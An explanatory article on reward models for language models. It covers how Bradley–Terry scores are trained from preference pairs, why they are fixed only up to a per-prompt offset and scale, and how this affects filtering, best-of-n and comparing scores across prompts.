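# What a reward model's score measures, and how it relates to answer quality and correctness

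## How a reward model is trained and where its score is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one answer to it and returns a single number, the score, which many papers call the reward. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges because training requires far more judgements than people can supply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used as few as 5,000 human choices to train a reward model for writing in a given style. The reward model then scored two million passages produced by the language model they were training.

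Researchers first used reward models trained on human preferences with simulated robots and Atari games, and later with chatbots, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other sources of reward for language models: automatic checks against a known solution, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which are written criteria that another language model applies to each answer. A reward model trained on preferences needs only a record of what people chose, not a known solution or a list of criteria.

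### Preference pairs

That record consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the one a rater chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater chose GPT-4's answer, which was correct, longer and more careful. The label does not record which of these features led to the choice.

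Many pairs have no correct answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts a polite apology, and the rejected one recommends saying you were busy. Even for factual questions, the label only records which answer was preferred over the others. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that every candidate may be wrong.

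Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people to grade each answer with a number, but found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Their experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Raters are therefore asked to compare answers, and nobody writes down the number that the reward model later returns. Some projects also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is, but before training, developers usually keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

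Collecting the pairs is slow, but raters can produce more of them from each reading by ranking several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Their contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so another competent rater would quite often have chosen a different label. Many teams that cannot afford human data use a language model as the rater instead.

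### One number in place of word predictions

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position in the text, the language model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this last layer with a much smaller one that has a single output, the score. The new layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

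The network processes the prompt and the complete answer together. In the usual design, which Lambert's *Reward Modeling* presents with code, the new layer computes the score from the hidden state at the last token. This layer's weights start out random, so the scores are meaningless at first. Training then adjusts these weights along with the rest of the network.

Starting from a language model matters because judging an answer requires understanding the prompt and what would be a fitting reply, as Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. A standard reward model doesn't look anything up, so on a factual question it can use only what it learned from pretraining and the preference pairs. It can be smaller than the model it helps to train. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters throughout,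 even for their 175-billion-parameter language model, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and the loss

Training needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. Nearly all reward models of this kind use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In its original form every item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks item A over item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, the rule becomes

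P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid, or logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score gap of zero gives 50 percent, and the probability approaches 100 percent as the gap grows. The formula uses only the gap, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on top of Mount Everest?" Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the surrounding air pressure, which is lower on the summit than at sea level, so it boils there below the familiar 100 °C. Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, puts the boiling point at about 70 °C, and the University of Notre Dame's *Vapor Pressure and Boiling Point* gives 72 °C. The three answers below and their scores are invented.

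| Answer | Content | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "About 70 °C." | Yes | 1.2 |
| B | A fluent, detailed paragraph explaining that water boils at 100 °C | No | 2.0 |
| C | "I don't know." | Makes no claim about the temperature | −1.5 |

The gap between B and A is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a rater comparing the two would choose B, the wrong answer, 69 percent of the time. The gap between A and C is 2.7, which gives a predicted 94 percent of raters choosing A over C. Each gap is the natural log of the odds that a rater prefers the higher-scored answer. For B and A, the odds are e^0.8, or about 2.2 raters picking B for every one who picks A. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes its reward model in this sense as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one.

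Zeng and colleagues derive this formula from discrete choice theory, which researchers had earlier used to describe choices such as which mode of urban transport to take. Suppose that a rater perceives each answer's score plus a random disturbance and picks the answer with the larger sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of picking A is exactly the sigmoid of the score gap. Under this model, the 31 percent who would pick the short, correct answer about Everest use the same scale as everyone else and differ only in their random disturbances. The model cannot represent the possibility that they know some physics and the others do not. Liu and colleagues list this among the method's statistical problems, since the basic model assumes one preference mechanism for all raters, although raters differ in expertise, attention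 and values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex process and does not claim that human values are a single number.

The formula gives a probability for every label in the dataset, and training makes the observed labels as probable as it can. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

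loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If a rater chooses B from the two Everest answers, the scores above give a loss of −log 0.69, or 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, because the scores gave that choice a lower probability. Each training step changes the network's weights slightly to lower the average loss, which tends to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. As that relative score rises, the loss initially falls at a rate equal to one minus the probability that the scores gave to the rater's choice. This rate is 0.31 when the rater picks B and 0.69 when the rater picks A, so labels that contradict the current scores affect the update more than labels that confirm them.

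Correctness affects this calculation only through the rater's choice. If a rater remembers 100 °C from school and picks B, the training step raises the wrong answer's score relative to the right one's, and the loss falls just as it would with a correct label.

Developers test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training, counting how often the rater chose the answer with the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of labelers in the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time, which is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other. This test measures only how well a reward model predicts raters' choices, so a model could do as well even if its scores reproduced every misconception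 the raters hold.

### From pairs to single answers

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers, but the finished network takes one prompt and one answer and returns one number. Hasanaliyev and colleagues describe this as translating data about preferences into a score for each response. This makes reward models practical, since a program can score answers as they arrive and sort them afterwards. It also makes the score easy to misread as an absolute grade, though training never set a pass mark or showed the network what an answer scoring 2.0 should look like. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against this reading, calling a reward model "not an absolute measurement device". *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines the score only for a fixed prompt, where higher scores mark preferable answers.

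Developers put the score to four main uses.

- **Best-of-n.** A language model generates n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, as in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022).
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** The language model in training, called the policy, generates answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.
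- **Filtering training data.** Developers score candidate examples and keep the better ones, a practice that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes in work on selecting preference data.
- **Evaluation.** Developers compare models, or versions of one model, by the scores their answers receive.

Best-of-n returns B from the three Everest answers. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would make answers like B more common. The method can still work in other cases. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. When raters tend to choose true answers, answers with higher scores tend to be true more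 often.

Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's score for several purposes in developing InstructGPT, and these are easy to confuse. The score served as the reward in training. They also used it to choose which version of their supervised model to keep, based on held-out prompts. To give plain GPT-3 a fair chance in the comparison, two of them each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before the user's instruction, and they chose the text that led to the highest score. Anthropic researchers cautioned in an early paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), that higher rewards need not mean better performance.

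### Four questions about one number

People usually look at a score to learn whether raters would prefer the answer, how strongly they would prefer it, whether it is good, or whether it is correct. The Everest answers show that these are separate questions.

With the invented scores, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 69 percent chance that raters would prefer B to A. This percentage doesn't measure how strongly they would prefer it. Raters who choose B might find it slightly more pleasant to read, or they might find A uselessly short, and the label in the dataset would be the same.

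Whether B is good depends on a standard that somebody has to state. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, had labelers rate summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions for cases where criteria conflicted. Labelers were told to put helpfulness first when collecting the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An answer like B could do well under the first instruction and badly under the second.

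Whether B is correct depends on the temperature at which water boils on the summit, which can be measured with a thermometer regardless of which answer people prefer. That measurement shows that A is right and B is wrong, although B has the higher score.

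## Why training fixes only score differences within one prompt

The three Everest answers have scores of 1.2, 2.0 and −1.5, but the scores would fit the training data equally well if all three were 10 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it.

### The proof

Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Take any function c that assigns a number to each prompt, and define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). The number c(x) is a prompt offset: it is the same for every answer to one prompt and may differ between prompts. For any two answers A and B to prompt x,

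r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Because r and r′ have the same score gap for every pair, they also have the same predicted preference probabilities and the same loss, both on each pair and on the whole dataset. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher score, is also the same because it depends only on whether each gap is positive. Best-of-n picks the same answer under r and r′ because adding c(x) keeps the scores in the same order.

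For the Everest prompt, subtracting 10 means setting c(x) to −10.

| Answer | Original score | Score minus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, "About 70 °C." | 1.2 | −8.8 |
| B, the fluent wrong paragraph | 2.0 | −8.0 |
| C, "I don't know." | −1.5 | −11.5 |

In both columns, B leads A by 0.8 and A leads C by 2.7, so the predictions are still 69 and 94 percent, and best-of-n still returns B. Nobody could tell from the raters' choices which column is right.

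*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the Bradley–Terry model underdetermined for this reason. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training language models from preference pairs without a separate reward model, defines two reward functions r and r′ as equivalent if and only if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f of the prompt alone. Its Lemma 1 states that equivalent reward functions give the same preference distribution, and its Lemma 2 states that they lead to the same best policy in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

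Lemma 1 covers full rankings as well as pairs. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, in which a rater picks the best answer with a chance proportional to e raised to its score, then picks the best of the remainder in the same way, and so on. For the ranking B, A, C the chance is

[e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.2 + e^−1.5)] × [e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^−1.5)] = 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.63.

Subtracting 10 from every score multiplies each exponential by e^−10. That factor appears in the numerator and denominator of each fraction and cancels, so the fractions don't change. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four answers. Their loss corresponds to the first fraction alone, so subtracting 10 doesn't change it either.

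### Why 4.0 does not beat 1.2

Suppose the same reward model gives 4.0 to a limerick about a cat, written in reply to a second prompt. This doesn't show that the limerick is a better answer to its prompt than A is to the Everest question, because no rater chose between the two and the loss never subtracts one of these scores from the other. If we subtract 5 from the score of every answer to the limerick prompt and leave the Everest scores unchanged, the limerick drops to −1.0, which is 2.2 below A instead of 2.8 above. The loss stays the same on every preference pair in the dataset, so the data don't determine which of the two answers should score higher.

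The dataset can be seen as a graph with a dot for each answer and a line for each comparison. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that if two reward functions have the same score gap along every line, they differ only by a constant within each connected part of the graph. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so no line connects an Everest answer to a limerick, and each prompt has at least one constant that the comparisons don't determine. A prompt can have several if, for example, raters compared answer A with B and C with D, but never compared A or B with C or D.

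The gaps must also be consistent with one another for scores to reproduce them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that exact Bradley–Terry scores exist only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, and that the scores are then unique up to an added constant. The Everest scores meet this condition because the log odds are 0.8 for B over A, 2.7 for A over C and −3.5 for C over B. If most raters preferred C to B while the other two log odds stayed the same, no three scores would fit all three comparisons, and training would return a compromise between them.

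The proof allows any function c, but a real network may be unable to represent some of the shifted scores. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that a model whose parameters are shared across items can have uniquely determined scores even when the comparison graph is disconnected. For example, if every score equaled some weight times the number of words, comparisons within prompts would determine the weight, and the weight would determine the gap between a limerick and an Everest answer. That gap would come from the assumption about word counts, because the two answers are never compared. Neural networks also share their weights across prompts, and trained ones do carry some information from one prompt to another, although the loss does not require this.

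NVIDIA warns in the model card for *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* that a higher score means higher quality only when the responses answer the same prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry scores therefore make it hard to set a trusted threshold for accepting an answer. A developer who filtered out training data scoring 3.0 or below would keep the limerick and discard all three Everest answers, and different offsets could reverse that result.

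Average scores over many prompts can be used to compare two language models if both answer the same prompts, because each prompt's offset enters both averages and cancels in the difference. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore use average scores on a common set of held-out prompts to choose between versions of a model. If one model had answered mostly factual questions and the other mostly requests for poems, the difference between their averages would have included the difference between the offsets of those prompts.

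### Where zero comes from

The training loss doesn't determine where zero falls on the score scale, so developers often choose a zero point. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of the internal features of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, reports a score of −7.19 for the answer "I don't know" in one test. The negative score doesn't by itself mean the answer was bad. As the post notes, only score differences for the same prompt matter. The meaning of a score's sign depends on how the developers set the zero, and in particular on whether they chose one constant for all prompts or a separate offset for each.

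Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 across prompts and answers from the original language model. They did this to keep the scale consistent, since in some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. The normalization shifts and rescales every score by the same amounts, so the average score for an individual prompt can still be far from zero.

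Ouyang and colleagues also used a single constant. Because the loss is invariant to shifts in the scores, they added a bias that made the demonstrations their labelers had written score 0 on average. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that an answer beat the demonstration for its own prompt. For example, if the demonstrations for two prompts score −1 and +1, their average is 0, but an answer to the second prompt that scores 0.5 is still below the demonstration.

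Neither Ziegler's procedure nor Ouyang's gives each prompt a separate offset. Rafailov and colleagues, however, write that earlier work normalized rewards to an average of zero "for all x", which would mean a separate offset for each prompt if read literally.

Training for Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind, did affect the offsets for individual prompts. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) let raters mark every option in a comparison as bad. The loss then treated the comparison as if it included a phantom option with a score of 0, and training pushed the real options below it. If a rater rejected all three Everest answers, the original scores would give the phantom option an 8 percent chance of winning, and the loss would be 2.48. Subtracting 10 from all three scores would raise that chance to 99.95 percent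 and bring the loss close to zero. The shift now changes the loss because the phantom option's score stays at 0.

The phantom option applies only to comparisons in which raters rejected every answer. For the rest, Glaese and colleagues added a penalty on the square of the summed scores in each comparison, which pulls the scores towards an average of zero. The Everest scores sum to 1.7, and to −28.3 after subtracting 10 from each, so the square rises from about 3 to about 801. The penalty also acts on each prompt separately, but it sets zero at the average of the answers the raters saw, so four excellent answers and four mediocre ones would be centred in the same place. Only the phantom option uses a judgement about whether the answers were acceptable.

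Direct preference optimization chooses the offset by writing the score as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in any set of reward functions that differ only by an offset for each prompt, exactly one has this form. A score of zero means that the policy gives an answer the same probability as the reference policy does, and a positive score means that the policy gives it a higher probability.

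Shifting the scores for one prompt can change which answer a user sees, even when shifting the scores for every prompt equally would not. Sparrow ranked candidate replies by the product of two numbers. The first was the sigmoid of the preference score minus its average over a validation set, and the second measured how well the reply followed a list of rules. Suppose that the validation average is 0, and that A gets 0.9 for rule-following and B gets 0.7. With the original scores, A wins by 0.69 to 0.62. If the scores for all prompts drop by 10, the validation average drops by 10 too, so A still wins. If only the scores for the Everest prompt drop by 10, both sigmoids become tiny, but B's shrinks less in proportion, and B wins. Ranking by the preference score alone would pick B in every case.

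### The unit is a separate matter

Changing the scale of the scores, unlike changing the offset, affects the training loss. Doubling the Everest scores widens the gap between B and A to 1.6. The order, pairwise accuracy and best-of-n choice stay the same, but the predicted share of raters who choose B rises from 69 to 83 percent. If the true share is 69 percent, the average loss over many raters is 0.62 with the original gap, 0.68 with the doubled gap and 0.64 with half the gap. Raters' choices, if there are enough of them, therefore determine the size of a gap but never the offset.

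The scale's unit, one unit of log odds, is also a convention. Many choice models divide the score gap by a "temperature", which is high when people choose inconsistently. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same positive number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The usual reward model loss sets the temperature to 1, which fixes the unit. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, follow the same formula with a different unit. In the version that *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses to rate language models, one unit of log odds equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, so B's lead over A would be 139 points.

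*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction in its measure of how well a model learns preference strength. The measure correlates true and predicted gap sizes, so replacing every score u with 2u + 5 leaves it unchanged. The same replacement changes calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with true ones. The 5 still cancels, but the 2 makes every prediction more extreme.

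### What distorts the unit in practice

A score gap of 0.8 corresponds to 69 percent only if training has recovered the log odds. Most preference pairs have a single hard label, which records that one rater chose B but not that 31 percent would have chosen A. For such a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.37 at a gap of 0.8 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so no finite gap minimizes it. Training produces a probability near 69 percent only when the network has to fit many similar pairs with conflicting labels and cannot memorize each one.

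A network with enough capacity can memorize the preference labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted preference probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry training, and adds a penalty that limits the growth of score differences. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) changes the labels instead. After each pass through the data, it moves the hard labels towards the probabilities the current model predicts, so a pair that appears rarely has little effect on the scores.

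Repeated answers make the problem worse. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each prompt had up to nine answers and each answer could appear in as many as eight pairs. They then processed all pairs from one prompt together, which stopped the overfitting and improved both accuracy and log loss on held-out data. Ziegler and colleagues likewise made only one pass through their data.

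Regularization, which penalizes large numbers in a model, tends to shrink the gaps between scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons between attempts at the same software task, with a penalty on the squared scores. Without the penalty, an attempt that won all its comparisons would have no finite best-fitting score, so the size of its lead depends partly on how strong a penalty the developers chose. The method also recentres the scores after every step, because only their relative values matter for the reward. Overfitting and regularization can therefore change the scale of the scores in opposite directions, and readers can't tell from the raw scores which effect was larger.

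### Comparing two reward models

Two reward models can differ in scale and in their offset for every prompt, so if one scores an answer 1.2 and another scores it 8, the difference means nothing by itself. This matters when developers combine several reward models, hoping that an error in one will not appear in the others. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the median and the minimum of several scores are meaningless if the models have different prompt offsets.

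Suppose one reward model scores answer A 1.2 and answer B 2.0, while a second scores A 1.0 and B 0.0. If a cautious developer uses the lower score for each answer, A wins by 1.0 to 0.0. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lower scores become 1.2 for A and 2.0 for B, so B wins. Averaging the two models' scores avoids this problem, since A leads by 0.1 with or without the shift. But the average depends on scale, and doubling the first model's original scores puts B ahead.

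Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the offsets by penalizing the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair, much as Glaese and colleagues had done for Sparrow. They add that reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as toxicity ratings, have no free offset. To deal with scale, Glaese and colleagues subtracted a running mean from the output of each of Sparrow's reward models and divided the result by a running standard deviation before adding the outputs together. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked how much their reward models agreed during reinforcement learning by comparing how the models ranked five answers to the same prompt, which depends on neither offset nor scale.

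## What scores carry across prompts in practice

The training loss doesn't fix each prompt's offset, but trained networks' scores still follow a pattern from one prompt to the next. Part of that pattern matches human judgements of quality.

### Predicting the average score from the prompt

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether the average score of a language model's answers to a prompt can be predicted before the model writes any. They took 4,000 prompts, split equally among chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, and had five language models answer each prompt 32 times. Three reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scored the answers. Using half the prompts, the researchers fitted a linear model to predict a prompt's average score from its embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that another network produces to represent the prompt's meaning. They tested the linear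 model on the other half.

The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in average scores that the predictions account for. Large random offsets would have pushed R² towards zero. For the reward model OpenAssistant-RM, R² was 0.46 to 0.59, depending on which language model wrote the answers. The other two reward models had lower values, 0.29 to 0.45 and 0.22 to 0.44. Some of the variation that the predictions account for comes from differences between the four categories of prompts. Among mathematics prompts alone, R² was 0.19 to 0.34 for OpenAssistant-RM and never above 0.12 for InternLM-RM.

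Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern, which they call speculation. Preference datasets usually contain many prompts with only a few answers each, so a network may generalize better if it uses one scale for all prompts. Some kinds of answer, such as refusals, may also lose comparisons regardless of the prompt, which would give different prompts a common low point on the scale.

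A prompt's average score can be predictable without showing how good the answers are compared with answers to other prompts. If a reward model added 5 to the score of every poem, the high scores would be easy to predict, but they wouldn't mean the poems were better than answers to other prompts. The researchers also used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the best expected score for its cost, and this worked better than always using the same model. But this method compares language models on the same prompt, so any offset shared by all answers to that prompt cancels. Testing whether scores can be compared between prompts requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model.

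### Selecting answers from a pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used human ratings for this purpose in *Poolwise*. They pooled answers to many prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, and averaged those answers' ratings. Their main pool came from HelpSteer, a dataset with 378 suitable prompts and four answers to each. One person had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. A random 454 of these 1,512 answers average about 2.83, and the 454 with the highest ratings average 3.73. The 454 answers scored highest by each of six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

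A reward model could beat random selection only by scoring the better answers to each prompt higher. To isolate the comparison between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write twelve more answers to every prompt. They scored these and subtracted each prompt's average from the scores of its four original answers, which kept the four in the same order. The average rating of the selected set still fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

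Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on preference pairs, had the largest drop. Subtracting the averages replaced half of its selected answers. The removed answers had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements 2.65, so the average rating of the full selection fell by half the difference, or 0.33. The model's lead over random selection shrank from 0.45 to 0.11 points. With all six reward models, the adjusted scores selected fewer answers from the third of prompts whose answers had the best ratings. The averages had therefore contained information about which prompts had received good answers.

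Two more pools tested other kinds of quality. For IFEval, whose prompts give instructions that a program can check, subtracting the averages lowered the share of selected answers that followed their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. The effect was smaller for a set of news summaries, where the amount of important content in the selected summaries fell for five of the six reward models, by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

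### Better ranking, worse selection

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their own reward models on groups of four rated answers, using a loss with two parts. The first penalizes errors in the differences between the four scores. The second penalizes the squared difference between the group's average score and its average rating. They trained one version with both parts and one with only the first. As a control, they trained a third version with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. They trained each version five times and tested the resulting models on 1,123 new prompts. The table gives the averages for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

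| Average ratings used in training | Pairs within a prompt ordered correctly | Average rating of selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version trained without average ratings was the best at ordering answers to the same prompt, but its selection was 0.12 points worse than the correct-average version's. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the same result. Common benchmarks for reward models, such as RewardBench, only compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer who relied on one could choose the wrong reward model for filtering a dataset.

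It is still unclear whether the better selections also lead to better language models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small language models on data chosen with the raw scores and with the adjusted scores, and two other language models acting as judges preferred neither result. But the judges usually changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

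### Variation that raters do not share

Reward models' average scores also vary between prompts much more than average human ratings do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much of the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts. This share is 0 if every prompt has the same average score and 1 if all answers to a prompt get the same score. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two answers to each prompt, the six reward models had shares between 0.34 and 0.64. The share for human ratings of the same answers was −0.01, which is zero within the error of the estimate.

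On HelpSteer, the share was 0.26 for human ratings and between 0.45 and 0.65 for eighteen reward models and AI judges. Random errors in a single person's ratings lower the human share, which may explain part of the gap. Correcting for these errors raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes the raters to be. The correction makes no difference on HelpSteer2, where the human share is about zero.

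The researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and rescored the answers to find out where the extra variation came from. The scores still clustered by original prompt, with shares of 0.44 to 0.59 on HelpSteer2. Much of the clustering must therefore come from the answers themselves, since answers to the same prompt tend to have a common subject and format. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic one. The part of the offset that tracks human ratings thus depends on how well the answers fit their prompt, which the network can't measure from the answers alone.

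Reward model scores can differ between groups of prompts even when human ratings show no clear difference. For example, among single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2, answers to the longer half had average reward model scores up to 0.39 standard deviations lower than answers to the shorter half, though people rated them about as helpful. Filtering by raw score would therefore remove a larger share of the answers to long prompts.

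Raw scores mix useful and misleading differences between prompts, and subtracting each prompt's average score removes both. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to separate the useful differences from the misleading ones by fitting separate weights for the prompt average and the rest of the score to human ratings. Neither this nor several similar corrections clearly improved on raw scores for new prompts.

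A better correction could still be valuable. Keeping each reward model's rankings within prompts but taking the ideal number of answers from each prompt would have improved the selections by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfect rankings within prompts would have added only about another 0.05. These ideal selections use the human ratings, including their random errors, so no real method could achieve the full gain.

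### Fixing the offset in training

One way to fix the offset is to train on absolute ratings. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating a person gave a single answer, and its loss is the squared difference between score and rating. Suppose a rater gives Everest answers A, B and C ratings of 2, 3 and 1. With the original scores of 1.2, 2.0 and −1.5, the average loss is 2.63. Subtracting 10 from all three scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but raises the regression loss to 131.3.

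In general, let e be the score minus the rating for each answer, and let ē be the average of e over the answers to one prompt. Adding c to every score makes the average loss

variance of e + (ē + c)².

The variance doesn't depend on c, so the loss is lowest when c = −ē, which makes the prompt's average score equal its average rating. For the Everest answers, this means adding 1.43 to each score, which lowers the loss to 0.58.

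In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and preferences for the same answers to compare regression with Bradley–Terry training. Their best regression model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and their best Bradley–Terry model trained from the same starting point scored 92.7, so fixing the offset did not clearly reduce accuracy. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data by an absolute threshold, and Bradley–Terry models only for choosing among answers to the same prompt.

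Later training can remove the fixed scale. Wang and colleagues got their most accurate reward model by training the regression model further with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss and then extrapolating the change in its weights. That model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.50 to 2.654.

Regression assumes that a rating of 3 means the same for a poem as for a mathematical proof. Ratings can also be too coarse to separate two answers. In Wang and colleagues' data, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Even so, training on ratings helped when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the two losses using the same base model and answers. The regression model's selections from the HelpSteer pool averaged 3.22, and the Bradley–Terry model's averaged 3.04. However, regression doesn't remove all the variation that raters don't share.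 Three of the six reward models in the main experiment had been trained on ratings, and 34 to 57 percent of their score variance on HelpSteer2 was still between prompts.

Absolute labels can also come from users' reactions to an answer. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort users' follow-up messages in real chatbot conversations by level of satisfaction. After dropping unclear cases, they had about 186,000 answers labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 give a score of 2.7. The loss compares these probabilities with a single answer's label, so shifting them all upwards for one prompt would make the predictions worse.

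Peng and colleagues tested the model on 948 other answers, measuring how often an answer that satisfied its user scored higher than one that didn't, regardless of which prompts they answered. The model did clearly better than reward models trained on preference pairs, but the test labels came from the same automatic procedure as the training labels. On the HelpSteer pool, where people had rated the answers separately, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the answers the model selected averaged 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models.

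User reactions also depend on what the user asked for. People often respond angrily when a language model correctly refuses a dangerous request, so even proper answers to such prompts would get low scores. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such reactions. Without the correction, their smaller model's accuracy on a test of proper refusals dropped from 90.4 to 28.5 percent.

A third approach is to ask raters to compare answers to different prompts. Each such comparison constrains the difference between the two prompts' offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes these comparisons for another purpose, to reduce labeling errors. Two answers from one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters can easily pick the worse one. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how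 quality varies and how raters make mistakes, pairs drawn from different prompts differ more in quality on average, so raters label more of them correctly.

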